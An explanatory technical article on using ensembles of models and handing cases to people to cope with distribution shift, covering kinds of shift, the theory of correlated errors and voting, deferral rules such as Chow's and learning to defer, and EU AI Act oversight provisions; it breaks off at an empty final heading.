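# Ensembles of models and fallback to human input as protection against distribution shift

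## Distribution shift, ensembles and human fallback

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning system and the data it processes in use. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings may be used in a noisy kitchen, or a fraud detector trained on last year's purchases may be used on purchases that involve new kinds of fraud. Accuracy often falls in such conditions while the system's stated confidence stays high, so nobody gets a warning. Two common defences are ensembles and human fallback. An ensemble is a set of models that run on the same input, so that software can average their outputs, count their votes or compare them. In human fallback, a person decides, advises or takes control when the system's output is uncertain. Many designs combine the two by calling a person when the models disagree.

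In AI safety research, the pairing of ensembles with human fallback goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei and colleagues described five research problems about accidents, including robustness to distributional change. They considered a model that is trained on one distribution and used on another. The model should often perform well on the new data, and when it performs badly there should be a signal, ideally followed by cautious action or a request for human input. Their examples of failure include a robot that cleans an office with the harsh materials it used on factory floors, and a classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody flags the case for inspection. They mentioned ensembles only briefly, suggesting research into whether bootstrapping, in which developers train several copies of a model on resampled data, could show how well a network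 performs on unfamiliar data. They were more specific about the obstacles to human input, noting that it may be unclear what question to ask and that in an emergency there may be no time to ask it.

### Kinds of shift

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three kinds of distribution shift. In each, one part of the relation between an input x and its correct answer y stays fixed while another part changes.

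In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, while p(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. An example is a camera that operated in daylight and now operates at dusk. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) classes changes in brightness and contrast as covariate shift. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a larger shift, where a model trained on photographs of dogs receives drawings of dogs.

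Prior probability shift, often called label shift, is a change in how often each class occurs, p(y), while p(x | y) stays the same. Patients with influenza look much the same in January and in July, but far fewer of them come in July. Suppose half the patients in the training data had influenza and the model outputs an 80 per cent probability of influenza for a certain patient, which is odds of 4 to 1. In a month when one patient in ten has influenza, the model still outputs 80 per cent for that patient. But the odds before any examination are now 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the correct odds for that patient are 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent.

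In concept shift, the correct output for a given input changes, so p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same. The *Environment and Distribution Shift* section of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives the examples of job titles, diagnostic criteria for mental illness, and the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States. Concept shift is difficult for both ensembles and human fallback because nothing in the input looks unusual. For example, five models trained on last year's diagnostic criteria will probably all diagnose by those criteria, even if the criteria have since changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk, makes the general point that inputs can look familiar even when the conditions for prediction have changed.

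The fourth kind is semantic shift, the arrival of a new class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a bicycle shown to a system with no category for bicycles. Any category the system picks from its fixed list will be wrong. The paper treats new categories and changed appearance as independent axes, so one picture can be far from the training data on both.

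The names for the kinds of distribution shift are not settled. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* classifies new classes as changed inputs, while one diagram in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* classifies them as label shift. So a claim that a method "handles distribution shift" means little unless the reader knows which kind was tested. A shift also doesn't always do damage. A classifier may recognize a cat just as well with a new sofa behind it, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that there is no general rule that a larger shift means a larger risk.

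### How an ensemble works

The members of an ensemble have to differ, because identical copies of a model give the same answer. The simplest way to vary neural networks is to start training each one from different random internal settings, which usually produces somewhat different networks even when the data is the same. A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks that share a design and training data but have different random starts. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used ten such networks in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a large comparison of methods on shifted data. Developers can go further by giving each member a different design or different data, such as records from different hospitals. They can also buy members from different developers. Each step removes something the members would otherwise share, but usually costs more.

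An ensemble must then combine its members' predictions, and neither voting nor averaging is right in general. Suppose three models put the probability of influenza at 55, 55 and 10 per cent. With a threshold of 50 per cent, a majority vote gives a diagnosis of influenza, but the average is 40 per cent, which gives a diagnosis of no influenza. Voting ignores each model's confidence, while averaging lets one very confident model outweigh two uncertain ones.

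Comparing the members' outputs shows how much they disagree, which averaging hides. Two members that both output 50 per cent have the same average as two that output 0 and 100. In the first case, the input may be ambiguous, like a scrawled digit between a 1 and a 7. In the second, the members have learned different rules that give different results on this input, which is the pattern one hopes to see when an input is unfamiliar. Ovadia and colleagues similarly distinguish ambiguity inherent in the input from uncertainty about the model's parameters, which more data could reduce.

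An ensemble's protection depends on its members failing on different inputs. If most or all of them fail on the same input, which is called a common-mode failure, voting cannot correct the error, and there may be no disagreement to reveal it. Correlated errors therefore reduce the ensemble's effective number of votes, which is the number of independent voters that would provide as much information as the ensemble does. This can be far below the number of models in the ensemble.

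### Forms of human fallback

The simplest fallback is abstention, where the system gives no answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) traces the formal study of abstention to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on classifiers that may reject a case. Deferral also passes the individual decision to a person. In the 2022 paper's running example, a model screens thousands of online purchases a day for fraud, and analysts see only the hardest, perhaps 5 per cent. Systems usually defer the cases on which the model is least confident, but this is not always the best rule, since people may find those cases just as hard.

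A system can also request advice from a person and still make the decision itself. In remote assistance for driverless vehicles, for example, a person elsewhere advises the vehicle but does not steer it.

Handing over control is more demanding, because the person takes on a process that is already running. Microsoft advises designers to have a system fall back at a set threshold, either to a person or to another automated method such as an older or simpler model, and to give the person enough time to react. It warns that the signal may come too late or go unnoticed, and that the person may not know how to take over or what to do afterwards. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich discusses an example, the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 near Buffalo, in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*. By his account, the autopilot had been compensating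 for ice on the aircraft without the pilots' knowledge, and when it could no longer do so, it returned control to a crew who did not understand the situation.

If no person is ready to take over, a machine can stop safely and wait. For a driverless car, the goal is a minimal risk condition, the safest state it can reach on its own, such as being stopped at the kerb. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists choosing safe actions while waiting for a person as a key challenge in its own right. The choice is harder for an aircraft in flight, which cannot stop and wait.

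### The two combined

In a hypothetical waste-sorting plant, five image classifiers label each item on a conveyor belt as paper, plastic, glass or metal. They were trained on the same pictures of household rubbish, starting from different random weights. When at least four agree, an air jet sorts the item. Otherwise, the jet pushes it into a side tray for a worker.

A disposable e-cigarette comes down the belt. The training pictures included no e-cigarettes, and the four labels don't include the useful answer, "battery, fire risk". Three of the five classifiers vote for plastic, one for metal and one for glass. Three votes is below the threshold, so the e-cigarette goes to the tray, where it can do little harm. The worker drops it in the hazardous-waste bin and records the right label, and the developers add the picture to the next round of training.

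The next e-cigarette is bright pink and shaped like a felt-tip pen. All five classifiers vote for plastic, so the battery goes into the plastics shredder without anyone looking at it, even though the worker was there and would have known what to do.

The threshold also affects how much work the worker has to do. If one item in twenty goes to the tray and the belt carries 1,000 items an hour, the worker sees 50 of them. In the week after Christmas the rubbish changes, the models disagree on one item in five, and the same worker faces 200 an hour. Leitão and colleagues criticise the research on deferral because most methods pick the best decision-maker for each case separately, without considering how many cases people can handle.

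### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

Ten items from the belt are enough to define three measures of how well such a loop works. Let the system's confidence be the share of classifiers that predict the winning label.

| Confidence | Items | Right on familiar waste | Right after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (four of five agree) | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 60% (three of five agree) | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. On familiar waste it is perfect here, since the system is right in four of five cases at 80 per cent confidence and three of five at 60 per cent. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself. With the threshold at four votes, it answers five of the ten, a coverage of 50 per cent. Selective risk is the error rate on the cases it answers. Here it is one in five, or 20 per cent, compared with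 30 per cent if the system had answered all ten.

After the shift, the confidences and coverage are unchanged, but selective risk has risen to 60 per cent. A common measure of the damage, used by Ovadia and colleagues, is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. It has risen from zero to 30 points (half of 40 plus half of 20). The plant's managers cannot see either increase, because calculating it requires the right answers, and as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* observes, a system in use usually comes with few or none.

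Good calibration is not enough either. A system that reported 70 per cent confidence for each of the ten familiar items would be perfectly calibrated but would not help in choosing which five to hand over.

### Two fair comparisons

An ensemble that beats its average member offers only weak evidence of its value, because under some common measures of error the averaged output mathematically cannot do worse than that. Running five models also takes about five times as much computation as running one, so an ensemble should be compared with the best single model that uses the same computation, which may be a larger one. Ovadia and colleagues made a partial comparison of this kind on image classifiers. They doubled the number of filters, the pattern detectors inside the network, and found that the larger single networks did no better than the smaller ones under medium to heavy shift. This result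 favours ensembles, though the computation was not quite matched, because doubling the filters throughout a network roughly quadruples its computation and the ensembles had ten members, although five were enough for most of the gain.

A system with human fallback should also be compared with a person working alone. Suppose the worker at the plant gets four of the five deferred items right. On familiar waste the joint system then scores eight out of ten, compared with seven for the classifiers alone. If the same worker would have got nine right by sorting all ten, the joint system saves labour but makes one more error. After the shift the joint score falls to six, while the worker alone would still score nine if the new rubbish caused no confusion. Saving labour may be a good reason to build such a system, but it does not show that the system makes the work safer.

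### Redundancy and oversight in the EU AI Act

European law mentions both measures for the AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which include remote biometric identification. It allows redundancy without requiring it. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and "technical redundancy solutions", which may include backup or fail-safe plans, are one way to achieve this. An ensemble could presumably count, but the article does not mention ensembles or require the redundant parts to fail independently.

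The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar means. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. These duties rely on the person to decide when to intervene, and Article 14 does not require a system to detect its own uncertainty and request human input.

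Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed both until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

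## What theory says about combining models

### Why averaging helps

When models predict probabilities and error is measured by the Brier score, the error of their mean prediction is lower than their average error by exactly the variance of their predictions. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. In the earlier example, three models put the probability of influenza at 55, 55 and 10 per cent. If the patient has influenza, the models score 0.2025, 0.2025 and 0.81, an average of 0.405. Their mean prediction, 40 per cent, scores 0.36. The difference of 0.045 is the variance of the three predictions, which is their average squared distance from their mean.

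The same holds for any ensemble. Let p be one member's prediction, q the mean of all the members' predictions and y the outcome. The member's error, p − y, equals (p − q) + (q − y), so its square is

(p − y)² = (p − q)² + (q − y)² + 2(p − q)(q − y).

Now average over the members. The term 2(p − q)(q − y) disappears, because distances from a mean always add up to zero. The average of (p − q)² is the variance, and (q − y)² is the ensemble's own score. Rearranging gives

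ensemble's Brier score = members' average Brier score − variance of their predictions.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) applies this result to classifiers with any number of classes by adding up the squared gaps across classes.

An ensemble cannot score worse than its members do on average, because the variance of their predictions is never negative, but it can easily score worse than its best member. On a single yes-or-no question, it can never beat its best member, because the mean lies between the lowest and highest predictions, and one of those is at least as close to the truth. An ensemble can beat all its members only over many questions, when different members do best on different questions.

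An ensemble can get worse even when its members disagree more. If the third influenza model had given a probability of 0 instead of 10 per cent, the variance would have risen from 0.045 to 0.067, but the members' average score would have worsened by more than that, so the ensemble's score would have worsened from 0.36 to 0.40.

### The floor under the variance

Adding members helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose that m models each estimate a number, that their errors average zero and have the same variance s², and that every pair of models has the same correlation r, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the standard proof of what follows. Split each model's error into a part that all the models share, with variance rs², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging leaves the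 shared part as it was and divides the variance of the rest by m. The variance of the average error is therefore

s²(r + (1 − r)/m).

The table gives this variance as a percentage of a single model's.

| Correlation r | 1 model | 5 models | 10 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 52 | 46 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 84 | 82 | 80 |

Adding models cannot bring the variance below rs². At a correlation of 0.4, five models remove 48 per cent of a single model's variance, five more remove another 6 per cent, and all further models together could remove only 6 per cent more. Since each model costs about as much to run as the one before, Chen concludes that fewer models are worth paying for as their correlation rises.

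### The jury theorem

The classic result on majority votes is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. As *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) summarises it, the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty if every voter is better than chance and votes independently. With two possible answers, better than chance means right more than half the time. Independence means that knowing one voter is wrong on a question doesn't help you predict whether the others are.

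Suppose three models each err on 10 per cent of inputs, independently. The chance that two particular models err while the third is right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9 per cent. There are three such pairs, and all three models err together 0.1 per cent of the time, so the majority errs on 2.8 per cent of inputs. With five models it errs on 0.9 per cent. Majority voting increases the error rate when each model is wrong more than half the time. If each of three models errs on 60 per cent of inputs, the majority errs on 65 per cent, and adding more models raises that rate further.

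Unless the models' errors are independent, their individual error rates are a poor guide to the error rate of their majority vote. Three models that each err on 10 per cent of inputs never produce a wrong majority if no two of them err on the same input. But suppose 15 per cent of inputs fall into three equal groups, and a different pair of models fails on each group. Each model still errs on 10 per cent of inputs, but the majority errs on 15 per cent.

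### Common-mode failures

Now suppose that 6 of each model's 10 points of error are common-mode failures, so that all three models err together on 6 per cent of inputs, and that they err independently on the other 94 per cent. Each model's remaining 4 points of error then amount to an error rate of 4/94, or about 4.3 per cent, on those other inputs. Two or more models err together by coincidence on about 0.5 per cent of all inputs. The majority therefore errs on about 6.5 per cent of all inputs, more than twice the 2.8 per cent it would if all errors were independent.

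To represent a distribution shift, raise the common-mode failures to 20 per cent of inputs and leave the models' behaviour on the rest unchanged.

| | One model errs | Majority of three errs | Very large panel errs | Share of the majority's errors where the three disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 10.0% | 2.8% | Near 0% | 96% |
| Common-mode failures on 6% of inputs | 10.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
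| After the shift, on 20% of inputs | 23.4% | 20.4% | 20.0% | 2% |

Voting still reduces error after the shift, by 3 points compared with 3.5 before. But it now removes only about an eighth of a single model's errors, down from about a third.

The last column matters for human fallback. Suppose a system calls a person whenever its three models disagree. If the models' errors are independent, the person sees nearly every input on which the majority is wrong. After the shift, the person sees one in fifty of these inputs, because the models all agree on the rest.

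### When some inputs are harder than others

Real failures can fall between those that all members share and those that are pure coincidence. A more general theory comes from work on N-version programming, a software engineering method in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) considered all the programs that programmers might write for a task and measured an input's difficulty by the share of those programs that fail on it.

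If two teams work independently, the chance that both programs fail on a given input is its difficulty squared. Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of the squared difficulty. The average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

If two models failed independently, the probability of both failing would be only (average difficulty)². Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each show tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another, equally likely condition. Each coin shows tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would show tails in 25 per cent of tosses. The true figure is 26 per cent, the average of 16 and 36, even though neither coin affects the other.

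The gap can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), gives an example in which 99 per cent of a program's inputs cause no failures and the rest have difficulties between 10 and 70 per cent. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003 per cent, but the true figure is 0.37 per cent, about 110 times higher. When one program fails, the other has a 64 per cent chance of failing too. A low failure rate is therefore no evidence of independence, which in this model requires every input to be equally difficult.

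An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in the 1980s supports the model's main prediction. As Littlewood and colleagues recount, it tested 27 independently written programs on a million inputs, and programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Voting still made the average group of three about ten times as reliable as the average single program, although some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

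The theory also fits deep ensembles well. Their members are independent draws from all the networks that one training procedure could produce with different random starts. The difficulty of an input is the share of those networks that get it wrong. As the ensemble grows, its majority vote becomes right on every input with a difficulty below one half and wrong on every input with a difficulty above one half. Adding members does not change an input's difficulty. If a shift raises that difficulty from 40 to 60 per cent, voting therefore goes from helping to hurting on that input.

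A shift can increase the number of programs a system needs even if every input still causes fewer than half of them to fail. In a hypothetical comparison by Eckhardt and Lee, the hardest inputs cause 5 per cent of programs to fail in one case and 15 per cent in the other, where hard inputs are also more common. The average program's failure rate is 11 times higher in the second case, and designers would need 21 programs instead of 9 to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion.

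### Forcing members to differ

Independent teams may still find the same inputs difficult, particularly if they use the same methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to forced diversity, in which a project requires its teams to work in different ways. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the chance that two programs both fail becomes

average difficulty for method A × average difficulty for method B + covariance of the two difficulties.

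The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the coin example, if the second coin instead shows tails 60 per cent of the time under the first condition and 40 per cent under the second, two tails come up in 24 per cent of tosses, less than the 25 per cent expected if the coins were independent. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* likewise shows that forced diversity could in theory do better than independence.

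That result does not tell a designer which methods to choose. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to allocate methods for certain systems that work as long as one version does. For systems that need two of three versions to work, as in a majority vote, they found no simple rule that works without assumptions nobody can check in practice.

Separating teams also has drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing reasoned that diversity would restrict communication between software and system engineers, and that this communication is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Every version built to a faulty specification can inherit the fault. Similarly, machine-learning models trained on the same wrong labels can learn the same errors, however different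 their designs.

### The effective number of votes

The variance formula gives a simple way to express how much a panel loses through correlation. If k models have a mean pairwise correlation of errors c, the variance of their average error is s²(1 + (k − 1)c)/k. For n independent models it would be s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)c).

With a correlation c of 0.4, nine models are worth about 2.1 independent votes and a hundred are worth about 2.5. Adding more models can't raise this above 1/c, which is 2.5 here. Kohli uses this formula, which comes from survey statistics, to measure panels of language models, and finds that nine models provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

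In the earlier example with common-mode failures, the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.57 before the shift, so the three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. After the shift, the correlation is 0.82 and they are equivalent to 1.1. A developer who measured the panel only on familiar data would overestimate its value after the shift.

### The ceiling on votes and routers

If every member is wrong on an input, no vote can be right, and neither can a router, which is software that picks one model to answer each input. If b is the rate at which all the members are wrong together, no vote or router can be more accurate than 1 − b. Chen also expresses this as a limit on how much combining can improve on the best single model's accuracy, which is that model's error rate minus b. In the example with 6 per cent common-mode failures, the limit is 10 − 6 = 4 percentage points,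 and voting achieves 3.5 of them.

Votes usually fall short of the ceiling because they are wrong whenever only a minority of members is right. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, studied this problem in language models that reach the same wrong answer through the same faulty reasoning. Instead of taking a vote, they had another model compare the arguments at the points where they diverge. This kind of method can recover a correct minority answer, but it cannot exceed the ceiling if it can only choose among the members' answers.

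The ceiling does not apply to methods that can produce an answer no member gave. Suppose one classifier at the waste-sorting plant gives an item a 50 per cent chance of being paper, 45 of being plastic and 5 of being glass, while another gives 5 for paper, 45 for plastic and 50 for glass. Plastic is neither classifier's top answer, but it has the highest average probability, at 45 per cent. A person can also choose an answer that isn't on the list, as the worker did with the e-cigarette.

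### Why pairwise correlation cannot reveal the ceiling

Developers often judge a panel's diversity by the correlation between pairs of models, but these correlations don't determine b when the panel has three or more models. Chen proves this with an example that amounts to two panels of three models, each answering four yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Wrong in panel A | Wrong in panel B |
|---|---|---|
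| 1 | None | Models 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | Models 1 and 2 | Model 1 |
| 3 | Models 1 and 3 | Model 2 |
| 4 | Models 2 and 3 | Model 3 |

In both panels, every model is wrong on half the questions and every pair is wrong together on a quarter of them. Independent models would produce the same rates, so every pairwise correlation is zero and the formula gives both panels three effective votes. Yet b is zero in panel A and 25 per cent in panel B. Panel A therefore has the higher ceiling, but its majority vote is wrong on three questions, compared with one in panel B.

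Larger panels make the problem worse. Chen considers a panel with some common-mode failures and fits a standard statistical model to its pairwise correlations. The fit gives the right rate of joint failure for two models. As the panel grows, the estimate of b falls towards zero, but the true b never falls below the rate of common-mode failures, so the estimate becomes increasingly optimistic. Chen finds the same pattern in real language models.

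The remedy is to measure b directly by running all the members on questions with known answers and counting the questions that every member gets wrong. Chen uses such a count to put a statistical limit on how much any vote or router could gain, before anyone builds it. But the calculation assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions in use, so after a shift the old count is weak evidence of the new b.

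### Shared bias after a shift

These formulas take the correlation between errors as given. A likely reason for it to grow after a shift is that training corrects errors only on the training data. Training pushes the members away from a mistake they all make on familiar inputs. It doesn't correct them on unfamiliar inputs, where they apply whatever rules their common data taught them.

The result can be a shared bias, an average error B in the same direction for all members. The ensemble's mean squared error is then

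B² + s²(r + (1 − r)/m),

and averaging does nothing to B². Recall the patient whose correct probability of influenza falls from 80 to 31 per cent when influenza becomes rarer. Suppose five models trained on the old data put it at 76, 78, 80, 82 and 84 per cent. Their average is 80, which is 49 points too high. In squared percentage points, the average member's error is 2,409 and the ensemble's is 2,401, an improvement of 0.3 per cent. The models also agree closely, so a rule that calls a person when they disagree would probably not be triggered. Adjusting the predictions for the new frequency of influenza would fix the error, but someone would have to know that the frequency had changed.

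Not every shift works this way. Blurred pictures, for example, might cause different networks to make different mistakes, and averaging would then remove more error than before. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. On image benchmarks, Abe and colleagues found that ensembles did about as well on shifted data as single models with the same performance on familiar data, even when the ensemble's members had different designs.

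Members could avoid a shared bias if they relied on different features of the input and the shift affected only some of those features. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out that a task often has many models that are about equally accurate but use different features, so an attack on one may not work on another. They propose switching models after someone discovers the problem. A vote has to work before anyone discovers it, so most members must already rely on features that still work after the shift. Relying on different features is impossible if the task has only one informative feature, and it doesn't help with concept shift.

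Different random starts do not guarantee different features, since all the networks may learn whichever one is easiest. Giving the members different measurements diversifies them more reliably. Aircraft designers do this with instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles, which Littlewood and colleagues call functional diversity. At the waste-sorting plant, one model could use a camera, another a scale and a third a metal detector. The pink e-cigarette would still look like plastic on camera, but it would probably be too heavy for a felt-tip pen and would set off the metal detector. Because the models disagreed, the e-cigarette would go to the worker's tray instead of the shredder.

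## What theory says about handing cases to people

### Chow's rule

Reviewing a case takes a person time, and the person may still get it wrong, so a system that hands over too many cases can do more harm than good. The classic rule for when to hand over a case comes from Chow's 1970 paper on abstention. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, describe the problem it solves as choosing which cases a classifier should reject to minimize its average loss, where a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and each rejected case has a fixed loss a.

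Each input adds one term to that average. The term is the chance of error if the classifier answers, and *a* if it rejects. The average is lowest when each term is as small as possible, so the classifier should reject an input whenever its chance of error on that input exceeds *a*.

If a person decides the rejected cases, the deferral cost a has to include the cost of the person's mistakes. Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 5 and the person errs 2 per cent of the time. Deferring a case then costs 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 7 on average. If the model's chance of error is p, answering costs 100p on average, so the system should defer whenever p is above 7 per cent.

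Many developers can't put a figure on these costs. They can instead choose a coverage, say 95 per cent, and use held-out cases to find the confidence level that 5 per cent of cases fall below. That level gives 95 per cent coverage only while new cases resemble the held-out ones.

### When the reported risk is wrong

Chow's proof assumes that the true probabilities are known. Suppose a shift causes the model to estimate a 3 per cent chance of error when the true chance is 20 per cent. Because 3 per cent is below the 7 per cent threshold, the system keeps the case. Its expected loss on each such case is 20, compared with 3 if the estimate were right and 7 if a person reviewed the case. Over 1,000 such cases, the expected loss is 20,000, compared with 7,000 under review.

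Lowering the threshold enough to catch these cases would mean deferring everything with a reported risk of 3 per cent, including familiar cases for which the report is correct. Each of those familiar cases would carry an expected loss of 7 instead of 3. If a share q of the cases with that reported risk come from the shift, keeping them all gives an average loss of 3 + 17q, so deferring them all reduces the loss only if q is above about 24 per cent. Deferring also helps only if the person stays accurate under the shift. If the person's error rate on the shifted cases rises from 2 to 15 per cent, a review carries an expected loss of 20, the same as the model's answer.

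Another approach is to look at the input instead of the model's confidence. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish ambiguity rejection, which rejects inputs close to the boundary between two classes, from novelty rejection, which rejects inputs that would be unlikely in the training data. One health-care system uses novelty rejection to withhold predictions for patients younger than those it was trained on. Novelty rejection can catch some covariate shifts and new classes even when the model is confident. It helps little with label shift or concept shift, in which the inputs look familiar, and it also flags unusual inputs that the model would have got right.

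### False alarms

When anomalies are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is an anomaly, and a detector flags 95 per cent of anomalies and 5 per cent of ordinary inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 anomalies and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs. The reviewer therefore receives 5,090 cases, and only 1.9 per cent of them are anomalies.

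With the costs used above, these reviews are not worth making. Even if the model is wrong on every anomaly and right on every ordinary input, it errs on only 1.9 per cent of flagged inputs, far below the 7 per cent threshold. A reviewer who errs on 2 per cent of flagged inputs would make about 102 mistakes, more than the 95 the model would have made. The reviews become worthwhile if the detector's false-alarm rate falls from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

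A shift can change these numbers in different ways. In the second row of the table, a harmless change, such as a new camera, makes the detector flag 20 per cent of ordinary inputs. In the third row, anomalies become 100 times as common.

| | Anomalies flagged | False alarms | Total reviews | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 | 1.9% |
| Ordinary inputs look unusual | 95 | 19,980 | 20,075 | 0.5% |
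| Anomalies are more common | 9,500 | 4,500 | 14,000 | 68% |

Both shifts multiply the reviewer's work, but only the second makes the reviews worthwhile. The number of requests alone doesn't show which shift has happened, so someone has to look at what the reviewer finds. The table leaves out fatigue and queues, which would probably make both shifts harder to handle.

### Learning to defer

The examples so far treat the person as equally reliable on every case. Madras and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2018 with learning to defer, a method that trains a model and a deferral rule together. Leitão and colleagues explain that the method can send the person cases on which the model is more certain, if the person does better than the model on them.

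Suppose half the scans in a clinic are blurred, and the model and the doctor each get 30 per cent of those wrong. The other half are sharp but show a condition that was rare in the training data, and the model gets 15 per cent of these wrong and the doctor 2 per cent. The doctor has time for half the scans. A confidence threshold sends the doctor the blurred scans, which gives an overall error rate of 22.5 per cent. Sending the sharp scans instead lowers it to 16 per cent. With the costs in the Chow example, the improved rule is to defer a case when the model's chance of error exceeds the person's by more than 5 percentage points.

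Nobody knows these chances in advance, so Madras and colleagues trained two neural networks to minimise a joint loss. For each training case, the loss is

(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (person's error + fee).

Here s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers. The model's loss is larger when it gave the correct answer a lower probability. The person's error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the fee is a constant added each time the system asks the person. During training, s is a probability between 0 and 1, so small adjustments to the deferral network change the expected loss smoothly. The main network can then specialise in the cases it keeps, because its errors on deferred cases don't count.

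Mozannar and Sontag (2020) used a single network with one extra output, "defer". *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) restates the training loss for each case as the usual classification loss for the correct class, plus (1 − c) times the same loss for "defer", where c is the penalty for deferring that case to the expert. If there is no charge for asking, c is 0 when the expert is right and 1 when the expert is wrong. The "defer" term then drops out when the expert is wrong, so training raises the "defer" output on the kinds of case that the expert gets right.

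For example, with ideal training on cross-entropy, a standard classification loss, the system's outputs for the classes and for "defer" are proportional to the class probabilities and the expert's accuracy, respectively. Suppose a scan has a 70 per cent chance of being benign and a 30 per cent chance of being malignant, and the expert is right about such scans 90 per cent of the time. The three outputs are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.9, or 37, 16 and 47 per cent. The system defers because "defer" has the largest output, as it always does when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best guess.

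The theory assumes that past performance is a good guide to how both the model and the expert will perform. Dang and colleagues list the standard assumptions: the training cases come independently from one distribution, the pool of experts is fixed, and the data include every expert's prediction for every case. If the clinic buys a new scanner that produces misleading images, the network will keep deferring the kinds of scan on which the doctor used to be better, whether or not the doctor still is. Updating the network is difficult because, as Leitão and colleagues point out, people see only the deferred cases once the system is running, so the new data lack human predictions for the rest. They also warn that a model specialised in the cases it keeps will be of little use on deferred cases if the experts become unavailable.

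Dang and colleagues relax several of these assumptions. In their setting, experts come and go, their accuracy can drift, an adversary may choose the inputs, and the system learns only whether the action it took was right. They prove a bound on regret, which is the gap between the system's total loss and that of the best fixed linear rule chosen with hindsight. Over T decisions, regret grows no faster than T to the power 2/3, so the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. This is an advance for changing conditions, but even the best fixed linear rule may be poor after a large shift. The algorithm also has to take some actions at random to learn, which is acceptable for sorting waste but not for decisions where one mistake is irreversible.

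### Guarantees when mistakes are irreversible

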